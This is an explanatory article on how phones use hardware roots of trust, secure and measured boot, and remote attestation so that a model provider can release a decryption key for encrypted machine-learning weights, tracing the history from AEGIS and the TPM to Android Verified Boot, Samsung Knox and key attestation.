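# Hardware roots of trust, trusted boot and remote attestation for delivering encrypted machine-learning models to phones

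## Why a model provider needs proof before it releases a key

In attested key release, a sender withholds a decryption key from a computer it does not control until the computer provides an attestation, which is a signed statement about its hardware and software. If the attestation passes the sender's checks, the sender releases the key. A hospital could use this method to send patient records only to machines in a known state. Here, the sender is a model provider, the computer is a user's phone, and the key decrypts a machine-learning model.

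A model consists mostly of its weights, a large set of numbers adjusted during training. Running the model on a phone gives quick answers and keeps the user's data off the company's servers, but it also puts the weights, which may have cost a great deal to produce, within reach of every customer. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers on the security of models that run on users' devices. Half of the proposed defences and about a quarter of the attack papers dealt with theft of intellectual property.

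### One phone and one encrypted file

Suppose a company, the model provider, has trained a speech-recognition model and sells an app built around it. The provider does not make phones. Every customer downloads the same encrypted model file, and the provider keeps the decryption key on a key server it runs. Most customers want transcripts, but one wants the model's weights, perhaps to put them in a rival app. That customer owns the phone and can replace its operating system, attach debugging tools or open the case. The provider cannot tell from the network request alone which customer is asking for the key.

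*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) lists a similar case among the uses of attestation, in which a manufacturer wants to protect a model inside devices it has sold, possibly from the customers who bought them. That manufacturer built the device, whereas the provider in the running example must rely on chips, start-up code and keys that other companies made. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2025) also treats the provider and the device as parties that distrust each other.

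Encryption protects the model file during the download and in the phone's storage, but not while the model runs, because the processor needs the weights as plain numbers to multiply them with the user's input. (Methods for computing directly on encrypted data exist, but Abdollahi and colleagues set them aside because they require so much computation and communication.) *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022), a report on servers for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says more generally that most encryption covers data at rest and leaves it readable in use. If the app decrypts the model in ordinary memory, whoever controls the operating system can copy it from there. Hiding the key inside the app doesn't prevent copying, because the phone's owner can look for the key there. According to *Amulet* (2025), a paper on shielding models while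 they run, developers often store models on devices without any encryption.

A phone owner who has the model's weights has what researchers call white-box access. The owner can copy the model, study its internals, and test more accurately whether a particular record was in the training data. Without the weights, the owner can only query the model and read its outputs.

The provider needs somewhere on the phone to decrypt the weights where the owner can't see them. Before it sends the key, it also needs a reason to believe that this particular phone has such a place.

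### A second, smaller system inside the phone

Most phone processors use designs from the British company Arm, whose security architecture, TrustZone, provides a protected place by giving the processor two worlds. Android and its apps run in the normal world, while a much smaller trusted operating system runs in the secure world. Each processor core is in one world or the other at any instant. It can switch only through the secure monitor, firmware at the highest privilege level that saves the state of one world and restores that of the other.

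Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2020) explains that a TrustZone chip isolates the two worlds by using two separate sets of physical addresses, so address 8000 in the secure set and address 8000 in the normal set are different locations. Each memory access is marked for one set or the other, and the memory system blocks accesses with the wrong mark. Secure-world software can reach both sets, but normal-world software can reach only the normal one. A controller divides the phone's main memory into regions and assigns each to a world. Only secure-world software can change this division.

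The chip's designer can also tie a device permanently to one world or leave the start-up code to assign it. Some components, including graphics processors, read memory directly. Many of these have no built-in way to distinguish the two worlds, so the designer or the start-up code has to set their memory access. That is awkward for a model provider, since a graphics processor is a natural place to run a model.

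Such a protected area is called a trusted execution environment, or TEE. *Trusted Execution Environment Provisioning (TEEP) Architecture* (Pei, Tschofenig and colleagues) defines it as an environment that runs only authorised code and prevents outside code from reading or tampering with its data. On most Android phones, the secure world is the TEE. A program that runs inside it is called a trusted application. In the example, the provider's trusted application holds the model key, decrypts the weights and runs the model. The ordinary app on the Android side passes it recordings and gets text back.

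Trusted applications usually have no network connection, so Android has to carry their messages. Pei and colleagues assume that the software that carries them may be malware. The two ends therefore sign what they send and encrypt the sensitive parts, so the malware can drop or delay a message but can't read its secrets or forge it. Android can also keep the secure world from running, in which case the customer gets no transcript but the weights stay secret.

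The trusted computing base, or TCB, is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. For the provider, this means the chip, the start-up code, the secure monitor, the trusted operating system and the provider's own trusted application. It excludes Android, which is its main attraction, because a system that large gives an attacker far more to exploit. The phone's main memory chips are harder to exclude. Arm says the secure memory on the processor chip is typically a couple of hundred kilobytes, while the smallest of the eight models that Abdollahi and colleagues tried took up 9 megabytes. Decrypted weights will therefore normally sit in the separate memory chips, whose contents Arm considers easier for an attacker to read or modify.

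### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, called a hash. Any change to the file changes the hash, and if the function is sound, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. Comparing two hashes therefore shows whether two large programs are identical. Engineers call the hash of a piece of software its measurement.

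A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The holder of the private key computes a signature over a message, and anyone with the public key can check that this private key produced the signature and that the message has not changed since. Anyone with the public key can also encrypt a message that only the holder of the private key can decrypt.

A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given party. The key in one certificate can sign the next, forming a chain. The key at the top is the trust anchor, which the checker decided in advance to accept. For an Android phone, the chain runs from a key inside the phone up to the phone's maker or Google. A provider that stores a few trust anchors can check millions of phones it has never seen, without anyone keeping a central register of every phone sold.

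### How the start-up sequence earns trust

The start-up code decides which memory belongs to the secure world and loads the trusted operating system. An owner who could replace that code would control both worlds, and TrustZone would protect nothing. Earlier code can check the start-up code before it runs, but then something has to check that earlier code. This chain of checks ends at a root of trust, which is the hardware, fixed code and keys that everyone must trust because nothing beneath them can check them. According to NIST's *Roots of Trust* (2016), designers often build roots of trust in hardware so that malware cannot tamper with what they do.

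On a phone, the root of trust includes the boot ROM, the first code the chip runs. It is read-only and part of the chip, so an attacker can't rewrite or swap it. The chip also has fuses, a kind of memory that the factory can write only once. They typically hold a secret key unique to that chip, so that breaking one phone does not break all the others of its type. They also often hold a hash of the manufacturer's public key, which takes up less of the expensive fuse memory than the key itself would. Bartock and colleagues point out that nobody can patch an unchangeable root of trust, and they advise designers to keep it as small as possible.

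Trusted boot is a general term for a start-up sequence in which each stage examines the next before running it. In secure boot, the boot ROM loads the second stage, checks its signature against the manufacturer's key, and runs it only if the check passes. The second stage does the same for the trusted operating system and for the software that will load Android. Phones also need rollback protection, because the manufacturer's old releases still carry valid signatures after someone has found security holes in them. Arm describes this protection as a hardware counter that can only go up, which the start-up code compares with the version of the software it is about to run.

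If the second stage fails its check, Arm expects the device to stop. If only the normal-world system fails, the designer may let the phone start anyway and withhold some secure-world services, so a phone that switches on and runs apps has not necessarily passed every check.

The provider also cannot see the result of secure boot, because all of it happens inside the phone. The US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) makes the same point about personal computers, where it says secure boot enforces a policy locally and has no mechanism of its own for attesting its state to an outside party. Measured boot keeps the record that such a party would want. Each stage computes the hash of the next, stores it where later software cannot alter it, and then runs the next stage whether it is good or bad. *Introduction to the Secure Boot Chain* draws the same distinction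 between verifying and recording, though it uses "trusted boot" to mean only measured boot. A phone can do both, refusing unsigned software and recording which signed software it ran.

### Getting the record to the provider

Remote attestation turns this record into a signed statement that a distant party can check. The usual names for the parties come from RFC 9334, an informational Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz and colleagues, which describes an architecture and defines roles but not message formats. The phone is the attester and produces evidence, a set of claims about itself such as hashes and version numbers. A verifier appraises the evidence. The relying party, which is the key server in the running example, uses the verifier's result to decide whether to send the key. The provider can run the verifier itself or use someone else's.

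The verifier needs information from outside the phone to judge the phone's evidence. The phone signs this evidence with a private attestation key. An endorser, normally the manufacturer, vouches for the hardware, for example by certifying the matching public key. A reference value provider supplies the expected hashes and versions, without which the verifier could not tell whether the reported ones are acceptable.

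Software must not vouch for its own integrity, so the architecture separates the part of the device that measures from the part it measures, and keeps the attestation key out of the measured part's reach. In a phone that starts in stages, the boot ROM measures the second stage, the second stage measures what it loads, and no stage can change the record of its own measurement. No layer exists below the bottom one to measure it, so the verifier has only the manufacturer's assurance that it can be trusted. Birkholz and colleagues define roots of trust as components that somebody has to vouch for because no evidence exists about them.

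An attacker could replay an old statement from a healthy phone. To prevent this, the verifier can send a nonce, an unpredictable number that the phone must include in the signed evidence. A matching nonce shows that the phone signed the evidence after the verifier sent the nonce. The measurements may still date from the last restart, perhaps weeks earlier, and software that was intact when it loaded can be compromised afterwards without changing its recorded hash. Birkholz and colleagues accept a version of this problem as unavoidable, since a device's state can always change just after it produces its evidence.

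### The release, step by step

Details differ between systems, but the bare sequence runs as follows.

1. The app asks the provider's trusted application to open the model. The trusted application has no key yet, so it contacts the key server, with Android carrying the messages.
2. The key server sends a fresh nonce.
3. The trusted application generates a new key pair and keeps the private key in the secure world.
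4. The phone assembles its evidence: the state of the boot chain, the hashes or versions of the secure-world software, the identity of the trusted application, the nonce, and the new public key or its hash. It signs all of this with the attestation key.
5. Android forwards the evidence and the certificate chain.
6. The verifier follows the chain up to a trust anchor, looks for revoked certificates, checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the claims with the reference values.
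7. The key server applies the provider's own policy to the result. If the phone passes, the server encrypts the model key with the public key from the evidence and sends it.
8. The trusted application recovers the model key and decrypts the weights in secure memory.

The public key in the evidence ties the statement to the delivery. Bartock and colleagues, writing about servers, explain that the relying party can use this key to send a secret straight into the TEE without trusting any other software on the machine. A provider can also send the whole model at step 7, as Abdollahi and colleagues do, instead of a key for a file already on the phone.

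Repeating all this whenever the customer opens the app would be slow, and impossible without a connection. The trusted application can instead seal the model key, which means encrypting it so that only the same phone, in an approved software state, can recover it. Arm describes a similar scheme for a phone's storage key, which is kept in ordinary flash memory, encrypted under the chip's unique key, until secure-world software decrypts it. Sealing also requires the phone to be in an approved software state. It reduces the provider's control, because a phone with a sealed key may keep opening the model after the provider learns of a flaw, until something makes the phone attest again.

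### What the provider has to believe

When the key server sends the key, the provider is acting on five separate claims.

1. The hardware is real: the evidence comes from a genuine chip of a type the provider accepts, and not from software imitating one.
2. The boot chain held: from the boot ROM to the trusted operating system, each stage checked or recorded the next before running it, and no flaw let other code in along the way.
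3. The secure-world software is the expected version: the trusted operating system and the trusted application match the reference values, and nobody has put back an older signed release with known holes.
4. The signing key has not been copied: the attestation key exists only inside the protected hardware that its certificate vouches for.
5. The key goes only to that software: nothing except the trusted application identified in the evidence can decrypt the key server's reply.

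The provider can observe none of these directly, and the evidence supports some better than others. It is clearest for the software version, because the verifier can compare one hash with another. For the boot chain, the evidence contains what the early stages recorded, and a flaw in one of those stages can corrupt both the boot and the record of it. A copied attestation key is worse, because whoever holds the copy can produce validly signed evidence for a phone that does not exist, with the hashes the verifier expects and a public key of their own choosing.

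The provider cannot detect such a copy from any field in the evidence. Pei and colleagues list what to ask about instead: how the manufacturer puts keys into its devices, which hardware and software can reach them afterwards, how anyone would discover a breach, and how the keys would then be revoked.

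## Measured start-up and attestation on personal computers, 1997 to 2009

The methods that phones use to check and report their start-up came from work on personal computers. A PC of the mid-1990s started in stages, and each stage passed control to the next without checking it. In *A Secure and Reliable Bootstrap Architecture* (1997), Arbaugh, Farber and Smith were surprised that researchers had paid so much attention to secure operating systems and so little to the code that starts them.

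### AEGIS and the chain of checks

Their design, AEGIS, divided the BIOS, the firmware built into a PC, into two sections. The first was small, and everyone had to take it on trust. It computed a hash of the second section and checked it against a stored signature. The second section did the same for the code on any expansion cards and for the boot block, a short program on the disk, which in turn checked the operating system's kernel. In an ideal chain, where each level checks only the next, the rule is:

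- I(0) = true
- I(i+1) = I(i) AND V(i)

Here I(i) is true if level i is intact, and V(i) is the result of level i's check on the level above it. One failure therefore makes every later level untrustworthy.

When AEGIS found a bad start-up stage, it fetched a good copy from an added memory card or from a trusted computer on the network. Arbaugh and colleagues considered simply stopping unacceptable for machines such as network switches, because an attacker could put one out of service by corrupting a single component. They estimated from benchmarks for a 90 MHz Pentium that the checks would add about 0.17 seconds to start-up.

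AEGIS was designed on the assumption that an attacker could not or would not replace the motherboard or the BIOS. A model provider can't assume that about a customer who wants the weights, so it matters that a phone's boot ROM is part of the processor chip. Like secure boot on a phone, AEGIS gave other computers no proof of its result.

### A register that software can only add to

An industry consortium, the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, later renamed the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), took the other approach, measured boot. It specified the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small chip with its own keys and protected storage. In *Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture*, Sailer, Zhang and colleagues (2004) preferred a record of the software that was loaded to secure boot, because secure boot needs one fixed set of rules. Remote parties may differ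 on which software is acceptable, and a record lets each of them judge for itself.

The TPM keeps this record in its platform configuration registers. In the version that the IBM team used, each register held 160 bits, the length of one hash from the SHA-1 function. Software could change a register in only two ways. It could restart the machine, which reset the register to zero, or it could ask the chip to extend the register with a new measurement:

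new = H(old || measurement)

H is the hash function, and the two bars mean that the chip joins the old value and the measurement end to end before hashing them. (PCs now need 24 registers that use the newer SHA-256 function, according to Intel slides published by INCOSE IL, a systems-engineering society.)

Take a PC that starts in three stages, a firmware, a boot loader and a kernel, whose measurements are F, B and K. Fixed code measures the firmware, the firmware measures the boot loader, and the boot loader measures the kernel, in each case before the new stage runs. The register passes through three values:

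- after the firmware's measurement, R1 = H(0 || F)
- after the boot loader's, R2 = H(R1 || B)
- after the kernel's, R3 = H(R2 || K)

If somebody replaces the boot loader, its measurement becomes B\*. R1 stays the same, but the next value becomes R2\* = H(R1 || B\*), which differs from R2. The final value becomes R3\* = H(R2\* || K), which differs from R3 even though the kernel is unchanged. A verifier that expects R3 can detect that something has changed.

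Once the new boot loader runs, it controls the machine and can send the chip a false measurement for the kernel or anything else. But the firmware recorded B\* before the boot loader started, so the register already holds R2\*. To reach R3, the boot loader would have to find a number x for which H(R2\* || x) = R3. Since R3 is also H(R2 || K), that means finding a second input with the same hash, which is infeasible if the hash function is sound. Extending the register several times doesn't help, because some step would need the same kind of match. A restart clears the register, but then the fixed code and the firmware run first and record B\* again.

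All this assumes that the chip works as specified and that nobody attacks the hardware. Sailer and colleagues explicitly left physical attacks out of their threat model.

### The signed report and sealing

To learn what is in the registers, a verifier sends a nonce, and the TPM uses a private attestation key to sign the nonce and the register values together. Software on the PC returns this signed report with the full list of measurements. The verifier starts from zero, applies the extend rule to each entry in turn, and compares the result with the signed value. The two will not match if anyone has removed, altered or reordered an entry, so the list itself needs no protection.

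A verifier that checks a machine before and after a transaction can still get two clean reports if somebody compromises the machine after the first report and restarts it before the second. Sailer and colleagues proposed adding to the measurement list a TPM counter that goes up at every restart, so that the verifier would notice. They called the result retrospective assurance. It may be enough for a shop that can cancel an order, but not for a model provider, which cannot take back a key after releasing it.

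Programs can also use the registers to seal data. According to course notes from OpenSecurityTraining, a program can set the register values that the TPM must hold before it will decrypt the sealed data. In the example, a program could seal a disk key to R3, and the TPM would not release the key if the register held R3\*.

A legitimate update changes the registers, just as tampering does. Unless the update software reseals the data to the new values in advance, the owner loses access to it. Losing a sealed model key would do little harm, because the phone could attest again and fetch another copy, but a user's only copy of a document could not be replaced this way.

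### IBM's attempt to measure a whole system

The TCG had defined measurements only up to the program that loads the operating system. Sailer and colleagues extended measurement to the running system by modifying Linux to hash every program, shared library and kernel module before using it. They also modified the bash command shell to measure scripts and its configuration files. The kernel kept an ordered list of the hashes and extended a TPM register with each new one. More than 99.9% of the measurement calls were for files that had not changed and needed no new hash, and each of these calls took about 0.08 microseconds.

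A typical web server produced about 250 entries. A standard Red Hat 9 desktop produced 500 to 600 after about a week, including 60 to 100 for shell scripts and similar files. The researchers had expected more entries. Terra, another research system of the time, hashed disk blocks instead of files and produced about 20 megabytes of hashes for a 4-gigabyte partition. Hashing files also made changes easier to interpret. When the IBM team installed a known rootkit (malware that hides an intruder's presence), the list gained a second entry, with a different hash, for the system's logging program.

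The verifier has the harder job because it needs a trusted hash for every file that any acceptable machine might load, in every version still in use. It cannot tell from an unknown hash whether the file is a new release, an unfamiliar program or a tampered one. When someone finds a flaw in an old version, the verifier has to move that version's hash to the distrusted list. One distrusted hash usually means the verifier cannot trust the whole machine, unless something isolates that program from the rest. Sailer and colleagues suggested that trusted third parties could sign approved hashes, but those parties would then have to maintain the list.

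A verifier cannot know in advance what the hash of some inputs should be. A bookshop's database, for example, changes with every order. The same server program can also behave differently with a different configuration file. The IBM team considered their system better suited to finding integrity problems than to proving that there were none. Sassu (2025) notes in *IMA Update Lessons Learned from Re-implementing IMA Measurement in User Space* that Linux developers later added enforcement, which extends secure boot to the running system.

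A model provider's list can be much shorter because it need not cover Android and its apps. But even a short, accurate list identifies software without showing that the software is free of flaws. In *Trusted Computing*, a report for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, Schoen (2003) stressed that a hash distinguishes one program from another but does not indicate the quality of either. A program's hash does not change when someone discovers a security hole in it.

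IBM's 4758 secure coprocessor ran one program at a time and loaded only code with a valid signature. Sailer and colleagues acknowledged that even in this very favourable setting, attackers had compromised applications because those applications handled untrusted input badly.

### Proving that a chip is genuine without identifying it

Each TPM contains a unique key pair, the endorsement key. If a chip used that key every time it had to be authenticated, verifiers could link everything its user did. Giving all chips the same key would prevent this, but Camenisch (2007) points out in *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* that this would not work in practice. Once somebody extracted the key from one chip and published it, no verifier could tell a genuine chip from a fake.

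The TCG first proposed an intermediary, the privacy certification authority, which knows the endorsement keys of all valid chips. The chip generates a new attestation key and proves to the authority that it is a genuine chip. The authority then certifies the key, and the verifier sees only the key and its certificate. The authority must be available for every transaction, yet as secure as an authority that normally works offline. It can also link each attestation key to a particular chip.

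Brickell, Camenisch and Chen (2004), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation*, found a way to do without that intermediary, and the TCG adopted it. The chip picks a secret number, f. An issuer checks once that the chip is genuine and signs a certificate on f without learning f itself. From then on, the chip can convince a verifier that it holds such a certificate while revealing neither the certificate nor f. The two schemes differ in what each party learns:

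| Party | With a privacy authority | With direct anonymous attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Authority or issuer | Which chip it is, and every new key the chip uses | Which chip joined, but not which reports it later signs |
| Verifier | That a genuine chip holds this key | That some genuine chip signed and, if the two sides agree, whether it has signed before |
| Both together | Exactly which chip signed | Nothing more, if the issuer follows the protocol |

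Anonymity makes it harder to reject a copied key. The chip therefore also sends the verifier a value N = ζ^f, where f is the chip's secret and ζ is chosen so that nobody can feasibly work out f from N. If somebody publishes the secret from a broken chip, verifiers can raise ζ to that power and check whether the result equals N.

When the chip picks ζ at random each time, nobody can link its reports. If ζ is instead derived from the verifier's name, the chip produces the same N each time it reports to that verifier and a different N for any other. This lets the verifier spot a key that turns up suspiciously often, but also lets it recognise returning users. With a random ζ, the verifier can catch only secrets it already knows about, so a thief who keeps a copied key private will go undetected, which is the dangerous case for a model provider.

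The privacy guarantee also had weaknesses. Leung, Chen and Mitchell (2007), in *On a Possible Privacy Flaw in Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)*, examined Rudolph's finding that a dishonest issuer could hide identifying information in its certificates and share it with verifiers, but they thought the attack unlikely to work in practice. Bernhard, Fuchsbauer and colleagues, in *Anonymous attestation with user-controlled linkability*, found that the formal definitions researchers used to judge such schemes could classify insecure schemes as secure. Anonymous attestation still spread beyond the TPM. Brickell and Li (2009), in *Enhanced Privacy ID*, presented Intel's anonymous scheme for hardware in general, with mobile devices and graphics chips among their examples.

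### The owner as the adversary

A TPM records a replaced boot loader in the same way whether a thief or the owner replaced it. Schoen considered this the central flaw of the design. In 2003, some banks claimed to require Microsoft's browser, and customers who preferred another one set it to identify itself as Microsoft's. Attestation would prevent this workaround, and any company with enough market power could then dictate what software its customers ran. He also warned of file formats that only approved programs could read, with decryption keys that had to come from a network server, and attested release of a model key uses the same arrangement.

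Stallman, the founder of the free-software movement, went further in *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, calling the technology "treacherous computing" because the machine holds keys that its owner cannot see and that other people can use to control what the owner does. He objected to the goal itself, so he thought no change to the design would help.

In *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, Schoen proposed letting an owner who was physically present make the TPM sign a report containing register values of the owner's choice. Malware could not use this override remotely, so a report would still expose changes made without the owner's knowledge. But outsiders could be certain what the machine was running only if the owner wanted them to be. The TCG's member companies resisted the idea.

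*EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003), an unsigned blog post in reply, compared the override to fixing the limitations of certificates by letting anyone forge them, and suggested that leaving attestation out altogether would be simpler. It also argued that users could decline a service that required attestation, and that some services would not exist without it because their providers could not protect their data. It pointed out that lock-in comes mainly from sealing, which Schoen had praised.

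Schoen answered the argument about choice by saying that a user who can refuse to attest, but loses access to the bank by refusing, is under heavy pressure to agree. He conceded most of the point about new services. He wrote that an override would make it impossible to prevent cheating in online games and would disappoint developers who wanted to trust remote computers while distrusting their owners.

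Model providers are in that position. An override would let a customer who wants the weights report an approved secure world and receive the model key. Attested key release is incompatible with Schoen's proposal, so anyone who defends key release has to argue that the service is worth the loss of control.

A contributor at Stanford CIS (2003) compared the override with legal rules against the misuse of attestation and could not decide between them, noting that companies can easily pass off an anti-competitive motive as a security need. Boing Boing's *The coming civil war over general purpose computing* (2012) emphasized who chooses the trusted keys. It contrasted a "lockdown" design, in which someone other than the owner chooses them and the machine refuses other software, with a "certainty" design, in which the owner chooses them and the chip reports to the owner. AEGIS would also have refused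 an unfamiliar operating system, but its designers were writing a tool to let administrators add their own signatures.

The feared system was slow to arrive on PCs. International standards bodies published the TPM specification in 2009, and many new computers already contained the chip, but Computer Weekly's *TCG releases TPM 2 specification for improved security* reported that few businesses had included it in their security plans. The 2003 blog post had predicted that attestation would come late because it needed a worldwide system for certifying and revoking keys. Stallman wrote in a 2015 postscript that the TPM had failed as a way to enforce copying restrictions through attestation, and that the chips then on sale were harmless.

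He withdrew that reassurance in 2022. He wrote that the newer TPM 2.0 did support remote attestation and that phones were already using it. Google's Play Integrity service checks whether a phone runs an official version of Android, so some banking apps would not run on GrapheneOS, a modified version. By contrast, the bank in Schoen's example could only ask which browser a customer used and had to accept the answer.

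A model provider could require less than such a bank does. The secure world protects its weights, so in principle the provider can accept any Android system the owner chooses, provided the secure-world software and the code that started it are the expected versions. The owner still could not inspect or change that part of the phone.

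## How phones gained a hardware root of trust and attestation, 2008 to 2019

The first Android phone went on sale in 2008. According to the Android Open Source Project, Android 4.4 (2013) added Verified Boot, a check on the system software. Android 7.0 (2016) added key attestation, which lets a remote server learn the result of that check.

### From the boot ROM to the secure world

Qualcomm designs the processors in many Android phones, and its *Technical Resources* page lists accounts of its secure boot from 2017, 2019 and 2024. The latest, *Secure Boot and Image Authentication* (Kannisto, 2024), explains that a phone maker takes control of a new chip through its fuses. The maker loads a configuration file that sets the fuses to turn on secure boot and store a hash of the maker's root certificate.

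The boot ROM loads the first bootloader from the phone's storage. The owner can rewrite that storage, so the chip copies the software into protected memory before checking it. It then works through these comparisons:

1. It hashes the root certificate that came with the software and compares the result with the fuses.
2. It follows the certificates down to the key that signed this release, and uses that key to check the signature on a table of hashes.
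3. It hashes each part of the software and compares the result with the table.

If any comparison fails, the chip rejects the software. The signature also covers restrictions, such as the type of software, the chip versions it may run on and, if the maker wishes, the serial number of a single phone. These restrictions prevent anyone from loading a validly signed Wi-Fi program in place of the secure-world operating system.

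Qualcomm and the phone maker both sign the most sensitive software, and the chip requires both signatures. Kannisto's reason is that outside software companies may find it easier to get assurance from one widely used TEE, such as Qualcomm's, than to inspect every phone maker's product, and this applies to a model provider too.

The first bootloader sets up main memory and loads most of the remaining software, including the secure-world operating system and the Android bootloader. On recent Qualcomm chips, a separate unit called the Trust Management Engine checks each piece and manages the chip's keys.

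Arm supports a free reference version of this early software, Trusted Firmware-A, whose *Trusted Board Boot* specifies what each key signs. In the standard arrangement, the root key signs a certificate containing the hash of the first bootloader and another containing a trusted-world key and a non-trusted-world key. The trusted-world key certifies the keys that sign the secure monitor and the secure-world operating system. The non-trusted-world key certifies the key that signs the normal-world bootloader, which on a phone is the Android bootloader. One company typically owns all the top-level keys. If different companies own the firmware of the two worlds, they can use an alternative arrangement with a separate root key for the normal-world bootloader. In every arrangement, the system halts if a check fails.

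By the time the Android bootloader runs, the secure monitor and the secure-world operating system are already in place.

### How the Android bootloader checks Android

The Android bootloader first checks whether the phone is locked. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Device state*, a locked phone starts only a properly signed system, while an unlocked phone shows a warning and starts whatever the owner has installed. The maker signs its Android releases with a private key and embeds the matching public key in the phone. Some phones, including Google's Pixels, also accept a public key installed by the owner, so they can run an Android version the owner signed even when locked.

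The Android Open Source Project's *Android Verified Boot 2.0* describes the reference implementation of these checks. The bootloader checks the signature on vbmeta, a small data structure that describes the partitions, which are separate areas of storage holding parts of the system. For a small partition, such as the one containing the kernel, vbmeta contains a hash, which the bootloader compares with a hash it computes from the whole partition. Vbmeta can also delegate a partition to another organisation by including that organisation's public key. The organisation then signs a separate vbmeta structure for the partition, so it can update the partition without a new signature from the phone maker.

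Hashing several gigabytes at every start would take too long, so for a large partition vbmeta contains the root of a hash tree. A 4-gigabyte partition divided into 4-kilobyte blocks has 1,048,576 blocks, whose 32-byte hashes fill another 8,192 blocks. The hashes of those 8,192 blocks fill 64 more, and the hashes of the 64 fit into one block, whose hash is the root. The kernel can check any block with four hash computations, one for the block itself and one for each of the three hash blocks above it. The signature has to cover only the 32-byte root.

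dm-verity, the part of the kernel that checks these blocks, works for as long as the phone is on, so it can catch a changed block days after start-up. It checks only what the kernel reads from storage, not what happens to a program in memory afterwards.

According to the Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot*, a phone that fails a check during start-up will not start, and the user has to recover it. If dm-verity finds a bad block later, the phone restarts at once and the bootloader switches to a more tolerant mode. The phone then warns the user that it is corrupt, and apps that try to read the bad block get an error. The phone stays in this mode until an update replaces the system, so the user has a chance to copy data off it.

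### Counters against old releases

Verified Boot also has to reject old releases that carry valid signatures. Each vbmeta structure contains a version number called a rollback index, and the phone stores the highest numbers it has accepted. A locked phone starts a release only if, for every position n,

rollback_index[n] ≥ stored_rollback_index[n]

If the stored numbers are 42 and 101, a release with 43 and 103 passes, while one with 43 and 100 fails. Many phones keep two copies of the system so they can return to the old one if an update fails. On these phones, the bootloader should raise the stored numbers only after the new copy has started successfully. Raising them earlier would block the old copy, which the phone might still need.

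These counters protect Android, and they reset to zero when the owner unlocks the phone. The earlier boot stages need their own counters. Kannisto describes one for Qualcomm chips that, if the maker enables it, makes a phone refuse an image once it has successfully started a higher version. Samsung encodes the lowest acceptable bootloader version in fuses, so that number can only rise.

Android Verified Boot starts from a bootloader that something else must already have checked. U-Boot's *Android Verified Boot 2.0*, which documents the feature in a widely used open-source bootloader, puts the bootloader's own integrity out of scope. The compatibility rules for Android 9, in the Android Open Source Project's *Device Integrity*, required phones with Verified Boot to begin verification from an unchangeable hardware key every time they started. How a maker built the stages between that key and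 the Android bootloader depended on the phone's chip.

### Samsung's measurements and its one-way fuse

Samsung covered more of those early stages in Knox, its security platform for phones. Samsung signs its bootloaders with its own private key and stores the matching public key in fuses at the factory, according to Samsung Knox's *Hardware-Backed Security*. But Samsung (2018) acknowledged that signature checks alone cannot distinguish an outdated bootloader from a patched one.

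Samsung Knox's Trusted Boot is a form of measured boot that keeps the hashes in secure-world memory instead of a separate TPM chip. Trusted applications can check these hashes before, for example, releasing a key from the phone's key store. Samsung also checks that the bootloaders, the kernel and the rest of the system come from the same build, whereas standard Android Verified Boot checks only the kernel and the system software above it.

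According to an early Samsung Knox paper, a phone that finds a bad signature can either stop or blow a fuse, called the warranty fuse or warranty bit, and carry on. The phone also blows this fuse if it loads an unsigned kernel or somebody disables a critical Android security feature. The change is permanent. A later Samsung Knox paper says that once the fuse is blown, the secure world loses access to the phone's unique hardware key and to a root key that depends on it. The owner can still make calls and run personal apps, but device-bound keys and the data they protect become unreadable, and services such as Samsung Pay stop working.

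The warranty fuse goes further than the restart counter that Sailer and colleagues proposed for PCs, because it stays blown even if a customer runs an unapproved kernel for an hour and then reinstalls Samsung's software. It also permanently excludes owners who tried another version of Android out of curiosity and had no interest in obtaining a model. The fuse records only tampering that the checks detect, so an attacker who gets past them leaves it intact.

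Knox Attestation reports this state to a distant party. The exchange works as follows:

1. The requesting company's server obtains a nonce from Samsung's attestation server and passes it to the phone. Samsung Knox's *Enhanced Attestation (v3)* specifies that the nonce expires after a short time.
2. A trusted application on the phone collects the evidence. Samsung Knox's *Knox Device Health Attestation* lists the requesting app's name, version and developer key, signed information about the state of the phone, and readings from the fuses.
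3. The secure world signs the evidence with a key derived from the Samsung attestation key, which Samsung creates for each phone at the factory.
4. Samsung's server checks the signature and the nonce, examines the evidence and returns a verdict, as Samsung Knox's *Device Health Attestation* describes.

In RFC 9334's terms, Samsung is both the endorser and the verifier, and the model provider is only the relying party. The provider does not have to maintain a list of good hashes for every Samsung phone, but it has to accept Samsung's judgement of which versions are acceptable. The verdict can cover the early boot stages because Samsung measures them and knows which versions it shipped.

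### Android's certificate for a key

Most phones are not Samsung's, and a provider would prefer one method for all of them. Android's common method grew out of its key store, which keeps cryptographic keys for apps. A trusted application, first called Keymaster and now KeyMint, performs the key store's sensitive operations in the secure world. Before Android 7.0, a server had no reliable way to tell whether an app's key was held there. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation*, the system accepted whatever the phone's driver reported.

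Android attests a key, whereas a TPM attests the contents of its registers. An app asks KeyMint for a new key pair and passes along a challenge from its server. KeyMint creates the pair and uses the attestation key to sign a certificate for the public half. An extension in the certificate describes the new key and the state of the phone when KeyMint created it. In version 500, the current schema, these fields matter most to a model provider:

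| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| attestationChallenge | The server's nonce |
| attestationSecurityLevel | Where the key is: Software, TrustedEnvironment (the TEE) or StrongBox (a separate secure chip) |
| verifiedBootKey | A hash of the public key that Verified Boot used to check Android |
| deviceLocked | Whether the bootloader is locked |
| verifiedBootState | Verified, SelfSigned, Unverified or Failed |
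| verifiedBootHash | A digest of all the data that Verified Boot protects |
| osPatchLevel | The year and month of Android's security patch |
| vendorPatchLevel and bootPatchLevel | The dates of the patches to the vendor's partition and to the kernel |

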